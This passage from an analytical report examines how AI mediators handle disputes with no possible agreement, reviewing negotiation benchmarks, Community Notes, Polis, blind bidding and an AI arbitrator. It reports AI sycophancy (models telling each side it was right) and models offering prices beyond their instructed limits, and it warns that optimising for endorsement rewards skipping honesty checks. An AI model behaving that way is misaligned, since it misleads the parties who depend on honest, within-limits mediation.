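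Tessler and colleagues similarly warn that seeking endorsement from large groups "might lead to short, bland statements that say little of substance". In the original small groups, outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators'. This eases the concern about blandness, but readers can all find a sentence clear and still interpret it differently.

The closest recent test comes from Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. They asked 44 students to draft policies on the minimum wage and on hiring foreign workers, and to win as much support as possible from 90 people whom an AI had interviewed. A language model predicted how much each interviewee would support a draft. Some students could listen to clips of interviewees explaining their views, while the others saw only the predicted levels of support.

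The researchers scored the final policies on several qualities, including how specific they were and how far they acknowledged other perspectives. They reported that hearing people's reasons led to policies that better acknowledged other perspectives, but reported no improvement in how specific the policies were. So a drafter can become more considerate of the other side without making a proposal any clearer. The study was small, and because the interviewees never saw the policies, it could not show whether they would have understood them the same way.

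Zaghouani proposes that every AI-written statement include a line naming the remaining value conflicts, together with a measure of "erasure". For each important critique, software would find the most similar clause in the statement and add a penalty that grows as the similarity falls. If the closest clause scores 0.3 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, the penalty is 0.7 times the importance of the critique. This could catch a critique that the AI has dropped, but it would be less good at catching vagueness, because a vague clause on the same subject might count as a close match. Researchers have yet to test the proposal.

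A mediator could check for vagueness more directly by asking each member about a concrete case before announcing an agreement. In the voting example, it would ask everyone privately whether the sentence allows a £20 fine. If their answers differ, the group has not agreed about fines, and the mediator can either propose more precise wording or report the disagreement. Members sometimes leave a point vague deliberately so that they can move on, which is not a false agreement if they all know the point is still open. The check will reduce the number of endorsements, so a developer who trains an AI mediator to maximise endorsement would also be training it to skip the check.

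## Whether language models can recognise a dispute with no solution

When software plays the parties to a dispute, researchers can set each side's limit, so they know whether a deal is possible. Such tests suggest that language models rarely accept a bad deal when they negotiate for themselves, but provide much less evidence about how models mediate. The main mediator tests use disputes intended to be solvable, and they reward agreement whether or not it is good for the parties.

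### Price talks in which no price works

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TERMS-Bench, in which a language model buys or sells a single item by exchanging offers and messages with a program that has a private limit and follows fixed rules. Each of 13 models took part in 1,800 negotiations, and in 600 of them no deal was possible.

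To create an impossible negotiation, the researchers draw a midpoint m and a gap q at random, then set the buyer's limit at m − q/2 and the seller's at m + q/2. In the original house sale, the midpoint is $232,500 and the gap is $15,000. A smaller gap makes the test harder because the talks look more like ones with a narrow zone of possible agreement. Each impossible negotiation is paired with one in which the limits overlap but the program has the same temperament and urgency.

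Twelve of the 13 models never reached a false agreement. The other, Qwen3.6-Plus, did so in 0.17 per cent of the impossible negotiations.

This result is weak evidence that the model can recognise an impossible deal. The program never offers or accepts a price beyond its own limit, so an impossible negotiation can end in a deal only if the model breaks its own limit. The instructions state the model's limit as a number and forbid it to accept anything worse. The researchers also tested three simple formulas that move 1, 10 or 30 per cent of the remaining distance to their limit with each offer. Although these formulas cannot recognise an impossible deal, they made no false agreements either.

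Some models did name prices beyond their own limits when no deal was possible: Qwen3.6-Plus in 37 of the 600 impossible negotiations, Grok 4.20 in 27 and GLM-5.1 in 24. None of the three did so in the 1,200 negotiations where a deal was possible. They seem to have given way when the other side would not come any closer. Nearly all of these lapses were harmless because the program on the other side kept to its own limit. If it had broken its limit as readily, more of them could have led to false agreements.

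### Who ended the talks?

A negotiator can avoid a bad deal without realising that no good one exists. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured AgentExit, the share of impossible negotiations that the model itself ended by rejecting further talks. AgentExit counts every such exit, whatever the reason, although they describe it as the model explicitly identifying that no deal is possible.

| Model | Impossible negotiations it ended itself | Possible deals it closed |
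|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 52.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.7% | 97.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 44.3% | 99.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 19.0% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3% | 99.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.0% | 97.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 16.0% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 15.0% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% | 99.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.5% | 99.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 7.7% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.5% | 98.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.7% | 99.3% |

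When a model kept negotiating, the program almost always walked away eventually, which its rules allowed after half the rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 won a larger share of the available gains than any other model, yet it ended only 34 of the 600 negotiations where no deal was possible.

GPT-4o-mini's perfect score is misleading, because it also walked away from 574 of the 1,200 negotiations where a deal was possible. In one, it could sell an item for as little as $30.90, and the buyer would have paid up to $51.60. It offered the item at $90, received one counter-offer and ended the negotiation.

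The exits of Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 are better evidence that a model can recognise an impossible deal. Across all the negotiations, no deal was possible in about 94 per cent of the cases where Kimi left and 97 per cent of those where Grok left. If they had left at random, the figure would have been 33 per cent. However, they stayed in about half of the impossible negotiations until the other side gave up.

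Staying in the negotiation was not necessarily a mistake, because extra rounds carried no penalty in the main test. But the models were instructed to reject when further bargaining was unlikely to produce an acceptable agreement. The differences in the table may therefore reflect how each model interpreted that instruction as well as how much it understood.

In another version of the test, Zhang and colleagues gave each model $100 and put it through up to 50 negotiations in a row, charging $8 for each negotiation and $1 for each round. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $416 on average and Grok 4.20 with $110, although Grok had been much quicker to leave impossible talks in the main test. Getting good prices seems to have mattered more than saving rounds, but each model completed only four such series.

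The researchers also had 11 of the models bargain over real products from Amazon's catalogue and showed them each product's price history. None reached a false agreement, and the researchers suggest that the price history made impossible deals easier to recognise. That doesn't follow, because the rate of false agreements was already close to zero without it. They would need to compare how often the models left the negotiation with and without the price history.

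### Estimating two limits instead of one

These models were negotiators, so each could avoid a false agreement by keeping to its own limit. A mediator cannot do this, because it has to estimate both parties' limits.

TERMS-Bench gives some idea of how hard it is to recognise a dispute with no solution, because each model had to estimate the other side's limit in every round. Most models had an average error of 11 to 13 per cent of the allowed price range. Their overall estimates of the other side, which also covered its urgency and temperament, did not become more accurate as the talks went on.

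Suppose a mediator is equally inaccurate about the house sale, where prices might fall anywhere between $200,000 and $300,000, and misjudges each party's limit by $12,000 on average. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero, their standard deviation is about $15,000 for each limit and about $21,000 for the gap between the limits. The mediator would then find a zone of possible agreement in the original sale, which has none, about 24 per cent of the time. If early possession created a zone $2,000 wide, the mediator would miss it about 46 per cent of the time.

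A mediator can ask the parties for their limits directly, which should reduce these errors if they answer honestly. It can also consider how they behave, but the models were poor at this. The program had a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive temperament. Zhang and colleagues asked each model for the probability of each temperament and scored the answers from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). Always giving all three the same probability would score 0.33. The models scored between 0.32 and 0.36, about the same as that guess. The task was partly unfair because, in two of the six kinds of counterpart, the researchers removed all signs of temperament from the messages.

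Better estimates alone might not be enough. In each round of a further experiment, the researchers gave models a statistically correct estimate of the other side's limit, urgency and temperament. This closed only 1 per cent of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's results and those of a near-optimal strategy, and it made GPT-4o-mini's results worse. A developer who gives an AI mediator an accurate probability that a deal is possible should therefore check that the mediator uses it.

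### Disputes that failed three times

*SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested mediators on a wider range of conflicts. An AI agent searched the web for real disputes in eight fields, including healthcare, law and international relations. A language model then turned each into a fictional scenario with two parties and up to four topics, and gave each topic a short list of options.

One scenario is based on the long dispute over closing Mount Sinai Beth Israel, a hospital in New York. In the fictional version, a hospital operator is losing more than $120 million a year and needs a regulator's approval to close the hospital. The two must settle what emergency care will remain, how much the operator will pay towards expanding other hospitals, what happens to the staff, and whether the operator must apologise for cutting services early.

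The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 played both parties. Each party had private instructions about its aims, its fallback if the talks failed, and how it divided 100 points among the topics. The AI mediator saw only the shared background and the conversation, and decided at every turn whether to speak.

Yun and colleagues wanted to credit mediators only for settling disputes that would not have settled without them. They ran each candidate scenario three times without a mediator and kept it only if all three runs ended in impasse. This left 40 scenarios, five in each field.

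They intended these disputes to be resolvable, but they did not verify that each had a deal better than both parties' fallbacks. They described the fallbacks in words and did not assign them points, so there is no exact way to check. The filter is also more likely to keep impossible disputes, since those fail every time.

Suppose that 90 per cent of the candidate disputes had a possible deal, and that a run without a mediator found an existing deal half the time. If the runs were independent, about one in eight solvable disputes would fail three times in a row. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 112 solvable disputes and all 100 impossible ones would pass the filter, so nearly half of the final set would be impossible. If each run found an existing deal only a fifth of the time, the impossible share would be about 18 per cent. The true figures are unknown, but a test built from disputes that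 repeatedly failed may include impossible ones even if its designers wanted to leave them out.

### What a consensus score rewards

SoCRATES measures success by how much the parties agree at the end. A language model rates their agreement on each topic from 1 to 5, and the researchers convert the average to a score S between 0 and 1. They compare the score with a mediator, S<sub>m</sub>, to the score for the same dispute without one, S<sub>u</sub>:

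consensus gain = 100 × (S<sub>m</sub> − S<sub>u</sub>) / (1 − S<sub>u</sub>).

If the parties reach 0.4 on their own and 0.6 with a mediator, the mediator has closed a third of the remaining gap, for a gain of 33.

Of the eight models that Yun and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest average gain, at 34.4, and Qwen3-30B had the lowest, at 15.7. The average across models was 41.3 for transactional disputes, such as sales, but 19.0 for legal disputes and 16.6 for conflicts inside an organisation.

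These averages cover 15 versions of each dispute, some with a third party, a longer history or angrier participants. On the basic version, Qwen3-235B scored 55.8 and GPT-5.4-mini scored 48.4. Low scores on the harder versions could mean that the models mediated less well or that fewer good deals were available. The score cannot show which, because a dispute that a mediator was right to end counts the same as one it failed to solve.

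To see the problem in the house sale, suppose the buyer and seller negotiate without a mediator and end at a rating of 2 out of 5, which converts to 0.25. The table compares three mediators.

| What the mediator does | Final score | Consensus gain | Combined effect on the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that no price will work, and they leave | 0.25 | 0 | $0 |
| Gets both to state their limits plainly, and they leave | 0 | −33 | $0 |
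| Persuades them to sign at $232,500 | 1 | 100 | −$15,000 |

If mediators are scored on how close the parties seem afterwards, one that produces a false agreement gets a perfect score, and the one that makes the disagreement clearest gets the lowest because the parties seem further apart than before.

The mediators in SoCRATES also had no way to end the talks. Either party could declare an impasse, but a mediator could only speak or stay silent, and its instructions were to help the parties or move the discussion forward. A mediator could still have advised the parties to stop, but it would have gained nothing by doing so.

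A second measure in SoCRATES rewards mediators for speaking soon after agreement falls. This makes sense when the parties have lost their tempers. But agreement can also fall because the parties have just learned something true, for example that their limits do not overlap. Trying to restore agreement quickly may then do harm. Even in these supposedly solvable disputes, speed was a poor guide to success, as the two quickest mediators, Solar-Pro-3 and Qwen3-30B, had the two lowest consensus gains.

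The formula for consensus gain also exaggerates small losses when the parties nearly agree on their own. If they reach 0.9 without a mediator and 0.8 with one, the gain is −100. This may help to explain why mediators' scores fell by 14 to 67 points when the parties were told to be accommodating, about as much as when they were told to compete.

### Other ways to measure success

An earlier test, *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025), used six scenarios from negotiation courses at Harvard Law School, each with several parties and topics. It measured success as the change in average agreement from the first ten turns to the last ten. In the hardest setting, where the parties had instructions to compete, agreement rose by 10.65 per cent with a mediator designed to be socially intelligent and by 7.01 per cent with a generic one.

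Liu and colleagues define agreement more broadly than SoCRATES does. A language model rates each pair of parties on five things: shared goals, a common understanding of the problem, agreement on terms, tone, and a shared way of making decisions. If the house buyer and seller understood each other perfectly and parted politely, they might score 1 for understanding and for tone, 0.5 for goals and for decision-making, and 0 for terms, which averages 0.6. If they had started at 0.3, the mediator would get credit for a large improvement even though they reached no deal.

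This score gives an honest ending some reward, but for the wrong reason. Two people who became friendlier but missed a good agreement would get the same reward, so the score cannot show whether the mediator knew which kind of dispute it was handling.

*ProMediConv*, the 2026 test in which some AI mediators closed disputes before dealing with every claim, has a different weakness. A mediator rewarded for closing cases may close them too early, because the reward doesn't depend on whether closing is right. Rewarding it for raising agreement has the same flaw and may lead it to continue too long.

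One remedy is to score the parties' gains and losses relative to their outside options. In the house sale, stopping would then score 0 and the false agreement would score −$15,000. Researchers would have to assign a value to each outside option, as TERMS-Bench does.

Another is to score the mediator's judgment separately from the result. At several points in the talks, the mediator would privately estimate the probability that a deal exists. Its penalty would be the squared difference between that estimate and the truth, which is 1 if a deal exists and 0 if it does not. If half the disputes in the test can be settled, a mediator that always says 100 per cent would have an average penalty of 0.5, and one that always says 50 per cent would have 0.25. One that says 80 per cent for every dispute that can be settled and 20 per cent for every dispute that cannot would have 0.04. Pressing the parties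 to sign would not improve the score, because their limits determine whether a deal exists.

### When language models play the parties

All these results depend on how readily the simulated parties agree. The program in TERMS-Bench never accepts a bad deal, although the experiments on the attraction of agreement found that people sometimes do. Language models playing the parties may also accept bad deals, but nobody could count such cases in SoCRATES because it assigns no point values to the fallbacks.

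SoCRATES instructs each party to pursue the topics it cares about most and be flexible on the rest. This suits disputes that can be solved by trading, but it is less suitable for testing impossible ones, because a party told to be flexible but given no exact limit may keep conceding after it should have left. It could then report a deal that a real person in its position would refuse.

Simulated parties sometimes reach agreement less often than people do. Talks in the basketball jersey dispute failed far more often when GPT-4o played the customer than when people played both sides. Yun and colleagues retested three of the mediators with Qwen3-235B playing the parties instead of DeepSeek-V3.2. The consensus gains changed, but each mediator kept roughly the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Such tests are therefore better for comparing mediators than for predicting how many real disputes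 they would settle.

The ratings of agreement can also be wrong. In SoCRATES they matched those of two trained graduate students fairly closely, with a correlation of about 0.8. In ProMediate, human checkers judged that the software had misread a party's attitude in 11 per cent of cases and were unsure about another 5.5 per cent. If a mediator deciding whether a dispute can be solved reads "I might consider it" as acceptance, it may announce an agreement that one party never made.

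### Telling each side that it is right

A language model may also fail to tell people things they do not want to hear. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng et al., 2025) tested 11 models for social sycophancy, which means protecting a user's self-image at the expense of honest advice. One experiment presented the same moral conflict to the models from each side in turn. In 48 per cent of cases, the models told each side that it was not in the wrong.

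Those models are now old, and developers can reduce the tendency, as Bergen and Kraus did by changing their AI interviewer's instructions. But both studies involved conversations with one person at a time. A model that flatters a single user might behave differently when both parties can read its answer.

Private flattery could also make a solvable dispute impossible to settle by making the parties overconfident. Suppose an AI mediator in the earlier $100,000 lawsuit, which had a $30,000 range of possible settlements, talks to each party alone and makes each 15 percentage points more confident of winning. The plaintiff now puts their own chance at 75 per cent instead of 60 and, after subtracting $15,000 in trial costs, wants at least $60,000. The defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at 45 per cent and, after adding their own $15,000 in trial costs, will pay at most $60,000. The parties can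 now settle only at exactly $60,000, and if either became more confident, they could not settle at all.

The mediator might then correctly observe that no settlement is acceptable to both sides, without recognising that it caused the problem. A developer can test for this by giving the model the same dispute twice, once as told by each party, and asking each time for the plaintiff's chance of winning. If the estimate is higher when the plaintiff is asking, the model is not yet ready to advise the parties separately on whether to settle.

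## What deployed systems do when agreement fails

Deployed services respond in different ways when people fail to agree. X's Community Notes shows no note, Polis shows a map of the disagreement, blind-bidding services report that two secret offers did not meet, and the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator drafts a decision. None of them is a full AI mediator, but a developer who builds one will have to choose among similar defaults.

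### Community Notes and silence

Community Notes lets volunteers on the social media platform X propose short notes that correct a post or add context. Other volunteers then rate each note as not helpful, somewhat helpful or helpful. As *Community Notes by X* explains, the software records these ratings as 0, 0.5 and 1, and looks for values that best explain them. It uses the formula that Konya and colleagues borrowed for their dialogues between peacebuilders:

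rating = μ + i<sub>p</sub> + i<sub>n</sub> + f<sub>p</sub> · f<sub>n</sub>

The software infers the slant of each person and each note from past ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. In the main version of the model, X shows a note if its score for appeal across the divide is at least 0.40.

Suppose 90 raters lean left (f<sub>p</sub> = 1), 10 lean right (f<sub>p</sub> = −1), all are equally generous (i<sub>p</sub> = 0), and μ is 0.2.

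| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating on the left | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Average rating on the right | 0 | 0.7 |
| Average of all 100 ratings | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Slant, f<sub>n</sub> | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Appeal across the divide, i<sub>n</sub> | 0.30 | 0.55 |

Note A is more popular overall, but only note B appears. The result would be the same with 900 raters on the left, because the formula attributes their extra support for note A to the note's slant.

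The rule can pass a note that only one side likes. In this example, i<sub>n</sub> is the average of the two sides' ratings minus 0.2, so a note rated 1.0 on the left and 0.2 on the right would just reach 0.40. X applies further checks that might stop such a note. Its software also penalises large values, which makes it harder for a note with few ratings to pass.

If a note doesn't qualify to be shown, readers see only the original post. They can't tell whether nobody proposed a note, too few people rated it, the raters split along their usual lines, or everyone thought the post was fine. An AI mediator that went silent when agreement failed would leave the parties similarly unsure why.

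Most notes proposed for X's Community Notes are never shown to the public. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas analysed 1.76 million notes from January 2021 to March 2025 and found that more than 90 per cent went unpublished, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Over 90% of X's Community Notes unpublished, study says*. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) reports that from September 2025 to March 2026, X showed 18.0 per cent of the notes written by AI accounts and 8.9 per cent of those written by people. AI accounts wrote 7.4 per cent of the notes, so about 90 per cent of all notes went unshown.

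Notes that do appear can be late. Fortune (2025) reported that the average delay had fallen from more than 100 days in 2022 to 14 days in 2025, which is still much too slow for a false post that spreads within hours. Columbia Journalism Review makes the more basic criticism that a system requiring agreement between people with opposing views will fail to correct misinformation on the most divisive topics. X's rule keeps it from showing corrections that only one side accepts, but as a direct result, some false posts stay uncorrected.

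### What AI-written notes have changed

In 2025, X began letting people submit AI-written notes, which human volunteers still rated. Eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 per cent of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) attributes an 86.0 per cent increase in the notes that X shows broadly to AI writers.

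The same paper found that most of the successful AI notes were on posts for which no person had proposed a note. AI has therefore mainly helped where nobody had written a note, which is weaker evidence that it helps when people have read a note and disagree about it.

AI writers seem to produce notes that raters accept. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports a field test in which 13.07 per cent of one AI writer's notes reached helpful status, a higher success rate than 84.7 per cent of human writers had. Only about 1 per cent reached unhelpful status. The AI achieved this even though it submitted its notes late, when they would attract fewer ratings.

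But better wording cannot settle every objection. R Street reports that raters' most common complaint about AI notes was that they were unnecessary, and someone who thinks a post needs no correction will reject a note, however well it is written.

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, which X introduced in February 2026. The language model Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it in response. This resembles the Habermas Machine's round of critiques, but the Habermas Machine always picks a winner, while a Collaborative Note still has to pass the threshold.

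The threshold depends on honest ratings, but contributors have a reason to rate strategically. New contributors earn the right to write notes partly by giving ratings that match the status notes eventually receive. Someone who finds a note helpful but expects it to fall short of the threshold may therefore do better by rating it unhelpful. An AI mediator that rewarded people for agreeing with the eventual group view would create the same problem.

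### Polis and a map of the disagreement

Polis is an open-source tool for large public discussions. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. They cannot reply to each other. The software places people who voted alike close together on a map and sorts them into groups. It then shows which statements are typical of each group and which have support in every group. Low and colleagues contrast this description of disagreement with the single statement their own platform produces.

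Polis finds shared statements by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement together. Suppose 60 people in group A and 40 in group B vote on statements about ride-hailing as follows. The last column leaves out a small adjustment Polis makes for groups with few votes.

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the company | 85% | 5% | 53% | 0.04 |
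| Let anyone with a car drive for money | 10% | 80% | 38% | 0.08 |
| Require the same insurance for every passenger | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.81 |

A majority supports the ban, but it gets the lowest score because group B overwhelmingly rejects it. Polis still displays it as typical of group A. If no statement had support in both groups, Polis would show users the two groups and what each believes, much like the lists of representative statements in social choice theory.

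Polis became well known through vTaiwan, a public consultation process that Taiwanese civic technologists and government officials built after the 2014 protests. In 2015 vTaiwan participants used Polis to discuss Uber, whose drivers were carrying passengers without taxi licences. Within days their votes divided them into two groups, one for Uber and a larger one against it.

Since participants could not argue with each other, they could gain support only by writing statements that more people would accept. They began to write about passenger safety, insurance and vehicle registration. The discussion ended with a short list of statements that nearly everyone supported, which officials used as an agenda for a public meeting with Uber, taxi companies and others. In 2016 the government introduced a new category of taxi that could take bookings by app and did not have to be painted yellow.

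This did not end the dispute with Uber. The company kept operating outside the taxi rules, faced heavy fines, suspended its service in February 2017 and returned two months later by working with rental-car firms. Taxi drivers objected to that too, and in 2019 the government tightened the rules on rental cars. The Polis discussion had found terms that most participants liked, but Uber had never agreed to be bound by them. An AI mediator that reports a group's common ground should therefore check whether the group included the people who would have to act on it.

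Another vTaiwan case, on selling alcohol online, produced wide agreement but no change in the law. Officials, merchants and groups worried about under-age drinking had argued about it for years. In 2016 several hundred people used vTaiwan to work out a compromise. A few approved websites would be allowed to sell alcohol, and customers would pay by credit card and collect their purchases at convenience stores, where staff could check their age. The government put these ideas into a draft bill, but vTaiwan had no power to make law, and Taiwan's alcohol law continued to ban online sales.

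vTaiwan's organisers report that about 80 per cent of the 26 issues it had handled by 2018 led to some government action. Officials helped to choose the issues and could favour ones on which they already wanted to act, so this figure does not measure how often Polis caused the action.

The map can also mislead. Polis always divides participants into at least two groups, even if they differ only slightly, so it may make a fairly united public look split. The map covers only the people who took part and the statements they thought of, so it will show no agreement about insurance if nobody mentions it.

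### Blind bidding and a plain "no"

Blind-bidding services handle disputes about an amount of money, such as an insurance claim. Cybersettle launched one in the late 1990s. The claimant enters the lowest amount they will take, the defendant enters the highest amount they will pay, and neither sees the other's figure. If the offer is at least as high as the demand, the case settles, often at the midpoint. Otherwise the parties learn only that there was no match, and they can bid again, negotiate or go to court.

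When a blind bid fails, the parties learn less than they would from an open refusal. Suppose a defendant offers $55,000 and the claimant demands $60,000. In ordinary talks, the claimant would treat $55,000 as the starting point for the next round. After a blind bid, the claimant knows only that the offer was below $60,000.

The defendant still learns something about the claimant's demand from a "no". If the defendant had thought the demand was equally likely to be anywhere from $40,000 to $100,000, a "no" would rule out everything up to $55,000 and raise the expected demand from $70,000 to $77,500. The defendant would not learn whether the claimant would accept less than they demanded.

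Because of that gap between bids and true limits, a "no" doesn't prove that no deal exists. Chatterjee and Samuelson studied the rule of settling sealed offers at their midpoint. Under that rule, a deal was possible in about 30 per cent of the failures in the house example.

Repeated bidding gives the parties other ways to manipulate the process. A defendant could start very low and raise the offer by $5,000 at a time until it matched, paying little more than the claimant's demand. A claimant who expected this would keep the demand high and wait. Services can limit these tactics by allowing only a few rounds or charging for each one. They can also make matching bids binding, so that a defendant who enters $70,000 just to test the claimant may have to pay it.

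Some services also split the difference when the gap is small, if the parties have accepted this rule in advance. The rule encourages parties to exaggerate. If it covers gaps of up to 10 per cent, for example, a claimant who expects an offer of $60,000 could demand $66,000 and receive $63,000.

The rule is worse for honest bidders. If the house buyer and seller entered their true limits of $225,000 and $240,000, the gap would be about 6 per cent and the software would bind them to $232,500, when the correct result was no agreement. The buyer would pay more than their limit and the seller would receive less than theirs. Parties who understand the rule can protect themselves by adjusting the figures they enter, but the rule then closes fewer gaps.

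Blind bidding, like Roy and Singh's encrypted check, tests only whether the parties can agree on price, so if they can't, they may still find a deal by adding another issue to the negotiation.

### An AI arbitrator that drafts the award

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched its AI arbitrator in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes decided on documents without a hearing. The AAA trained it on its own past construction awards and expert-labelled examples, according to *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). By December 2026 the service also covered documents-only commercial disputes.

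The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set out what happens:

1. Both parties agree to use the service and consent to a preliminary decision by the AI.
2. They submit their arguments and evidence, usually with ten business days for each stage.
3. The AI summarises the submissions, and the parties comment on the summaries.
4. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons.
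5. A human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs the final award.

The rules also let the parties pause the case for up to 30 days to try mediation, or longer if both agree. At the start, they can choose a non-binding award, which neither may later use as evidence. That option would let an AI mediator get an outside opinion without handing over the decision.

If a respondent refuses the AI and the parties' contract already requires arbitration under the association's rules, the case moves to the association's ordinary arbitration procedure. If there is no such contract, arbitration takes place only if the respondent agrees to it.

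The parties can't easily check the human review. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page explains that they see the summaries but not the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. So they can't tell whether the human changed the AI's conclusion or merely signed it. Under the rules, the AI also selects the human arbitrator from the association's list, though a party can object on grounds such as bias.

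*The AI Arbitrator*, an opinion piece on the American Arbitration Association's website, acknowledges the worry that humans will "rubber-stamp" the AI's drafts but expresses trust that they will be especially careful. The law firm Travers Smith suggests that parties would want to know whether human reviewers had confirmed or overturned the AI's decisions. The association could address this fairly simply by publishing how often reviewers change the result, and not just the wording. A low rate would be ambiguous, since it could mean that the drafts were good or that the reviews were superficial. The association could test the reviewers by occasionally giving them drafts from practice cases that contain known errors.

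Courts may also ask who decided the case. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside an award because of overreliance on AI. In the United States, *LaPaglia v. Valve* raised the question of whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI has outsourced the job, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. The association's parties consent to an AI draft, which should make that objection harder to raise. But they also consent to a human review, and could still object if no real review took place.

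Use of the service seems to have started slowly. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the service had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both parties must consent. For comparison, the American Arbitration Association received 580,000 cases of all kinds in 2025. The association's page on the AI arbitrator gives savings of 35 to 45 per cent in cost and 20 to 25 per cent in time, but not the number of completed cases. Quinn Emanuel quoted the same ranges when it reported no awards, so they must have begun as estimates.

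If such a service becomes common, it could make settlements less likely, because lower costs leave a narrower range of possible settlements. The parties to the earlier $100,000 lawsuit could settle if their estimates of the plaintiff's chances differed by less than 30 percentage points. If AI arbitration cost the two sides only $5,000 in total, including the $2,500 filing fee, their estimates would have to differ by less than five points for them to settle. But failing to settle would also cost them much less.

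The American Arbitration Association offers a separate tool, the Resolution Simulator, that might widen the difference between the parties' estimates. *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* describes it as predicting an outcome for one party that is preparing a case or a settlement. Because it uses only that party's submission, each side could get a prediction that favours it. The parties would learn more from a joint non-binding award based on both submissions.

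### Sankary's unopened figure

The mediator Myer Sankary used ChatGPT as a possible decision-maker in a stalled dispute. A landlord wanted $550,000 from a lease guarantor, who refused to pay more than $120,000. Sankary asked ChatGPT what figure to propose, and it recommended $275,000. He thought this was more than the guarantor would pay, so instead of proposing it, he asked both sides' lawyers whether their clients would accept ChatGPT's figure without seeing it if the talks failed. They agreed. According to the Program on Negotiation, the parties then resumed bargaining to avoid letting ChatGPT decide, and the landlord accepted $270,000.

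The parties changed what would happen without a deal when they agreed to the hidden figure. The guarantor could previously refuse to pay more than $120,000 and wait for a lawsuit, but now would have to pay an unknown amount if they didn't settle. If the guarantor thought the figure was equally likely to be anywhere between the two sides' positions, the average would be $335,000, so settling for $270,000 might look attractive. The landlord might accept less than $335,000 to avoid the risk of a very low figure. The settlement therefore doesn't prove that a deal was possible when Sankary first reached an impasse, or that both sides did better than they would have in court.

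The settlement was only $5,000 from the hidden figure, but this is weak evidence that ChatGPT judged the case well. Sankary knew the figure and could have guided the parties towards it without meaning to. ChatGPT's recommendation was also exactly half of the landlord's demand, a number someone could have reached without knowing anything about the lease.

A settlement followed an unopened AI recommendation in this case, but one case isn't enough to tell how often this happens or whether the parties would have settled anyway. A sealed figure from a retired judge or a random number generator might have worked equally well. The story also comes from people interested in new uses of AI in mediation, who are more likely to write about a success than about a case in which the parties opened the figure and one refused to pay. Researchers could test the effect of the AI figure by giving some stalled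 pairs a sealed AI figure, some a sealed human figure and some neither, without telling the mediator the number.

### Who accepts the default

| Design | What happens without agreement | Who accepted this beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Community Notes | Readers see only the post | Volunteers who write and rate notes; readers and authors accept it only by using X |
| Polis in vTaiwan | The public sees a map, and the government decides whether to act | Participants, but not everyone the law would affect |
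| Blind bidding | The parties learn that their bids did not match | Both parties |
| AI arbitrator | The AI drafts an award and a human finalises it | Both parties, in advance or after the dispute arises |
| Sankary's use of ChatGPT | The parties accept a figure they have not seen | Both parties, after talks stalled |

In the three designs for disputes between two parties, both parties are asked for their consent. This would be hard in the two designs for large groups, because X cannot ask everyone who might read a post, and a government cannot let each driver or drinker veto a law. The defaults in the large-group designs are also less forceful, since neither silence nor a map by itself requires anyone to do anything.

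Even so, a weak default can favour one side. If a note fails, the misleading post stays uncorrected, so people who like the post can win by preventing agreement. An opponent of online alcohol sales could similarly be content with a map that led to no new law. In arbitration, the side that expects a favourable award has this advantage, and in blind bidding it is the side with the better outside option.

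An AI mediator should therefore explain its default before the talks start, when the parties can still object to it. If it waits until they are stuck, the side the default favours has little reason to accept a different one. Sankary's parties did agree on a default after they were stuck, but neither knew which of them the hidden figure would favour.

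## The ethical arguments for each response

Consent alone does not settle how an AI mediator should behave when it can find no compromise, because two parties can consent to a default that later serves them badly. There are good moral arguments for telling the parties that it has found none, for taking a side, and for continuing to search, but each depends on premises that are true only in some disputes.

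### Telling the parties

The argument for telling the parties rests on their right to decide how to handle their own dispute. They can't use that right well without knowing their prospects, and a mediator that has talked to both sides in private may know more about those prospects than either party does. If it keeps its doubts to itself, it makes part of the decision for them. Suppose the house buyer has until Friday to make an offer on a similar house nearby. If the mediator thinks the talks are hopeless but schedules another session for Monday, the buyer may lose the other house as well.

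The main objection is that the mediator may be wrong. In the earlier example, a mediator that ruled out a deal after three failed rounds would be wrong in more than one case in six. Few parties would discover the mistake, because people who believe that no deal exists stop looking for one. Some would also harden their positions, believing that the other side could not be reasoned with.

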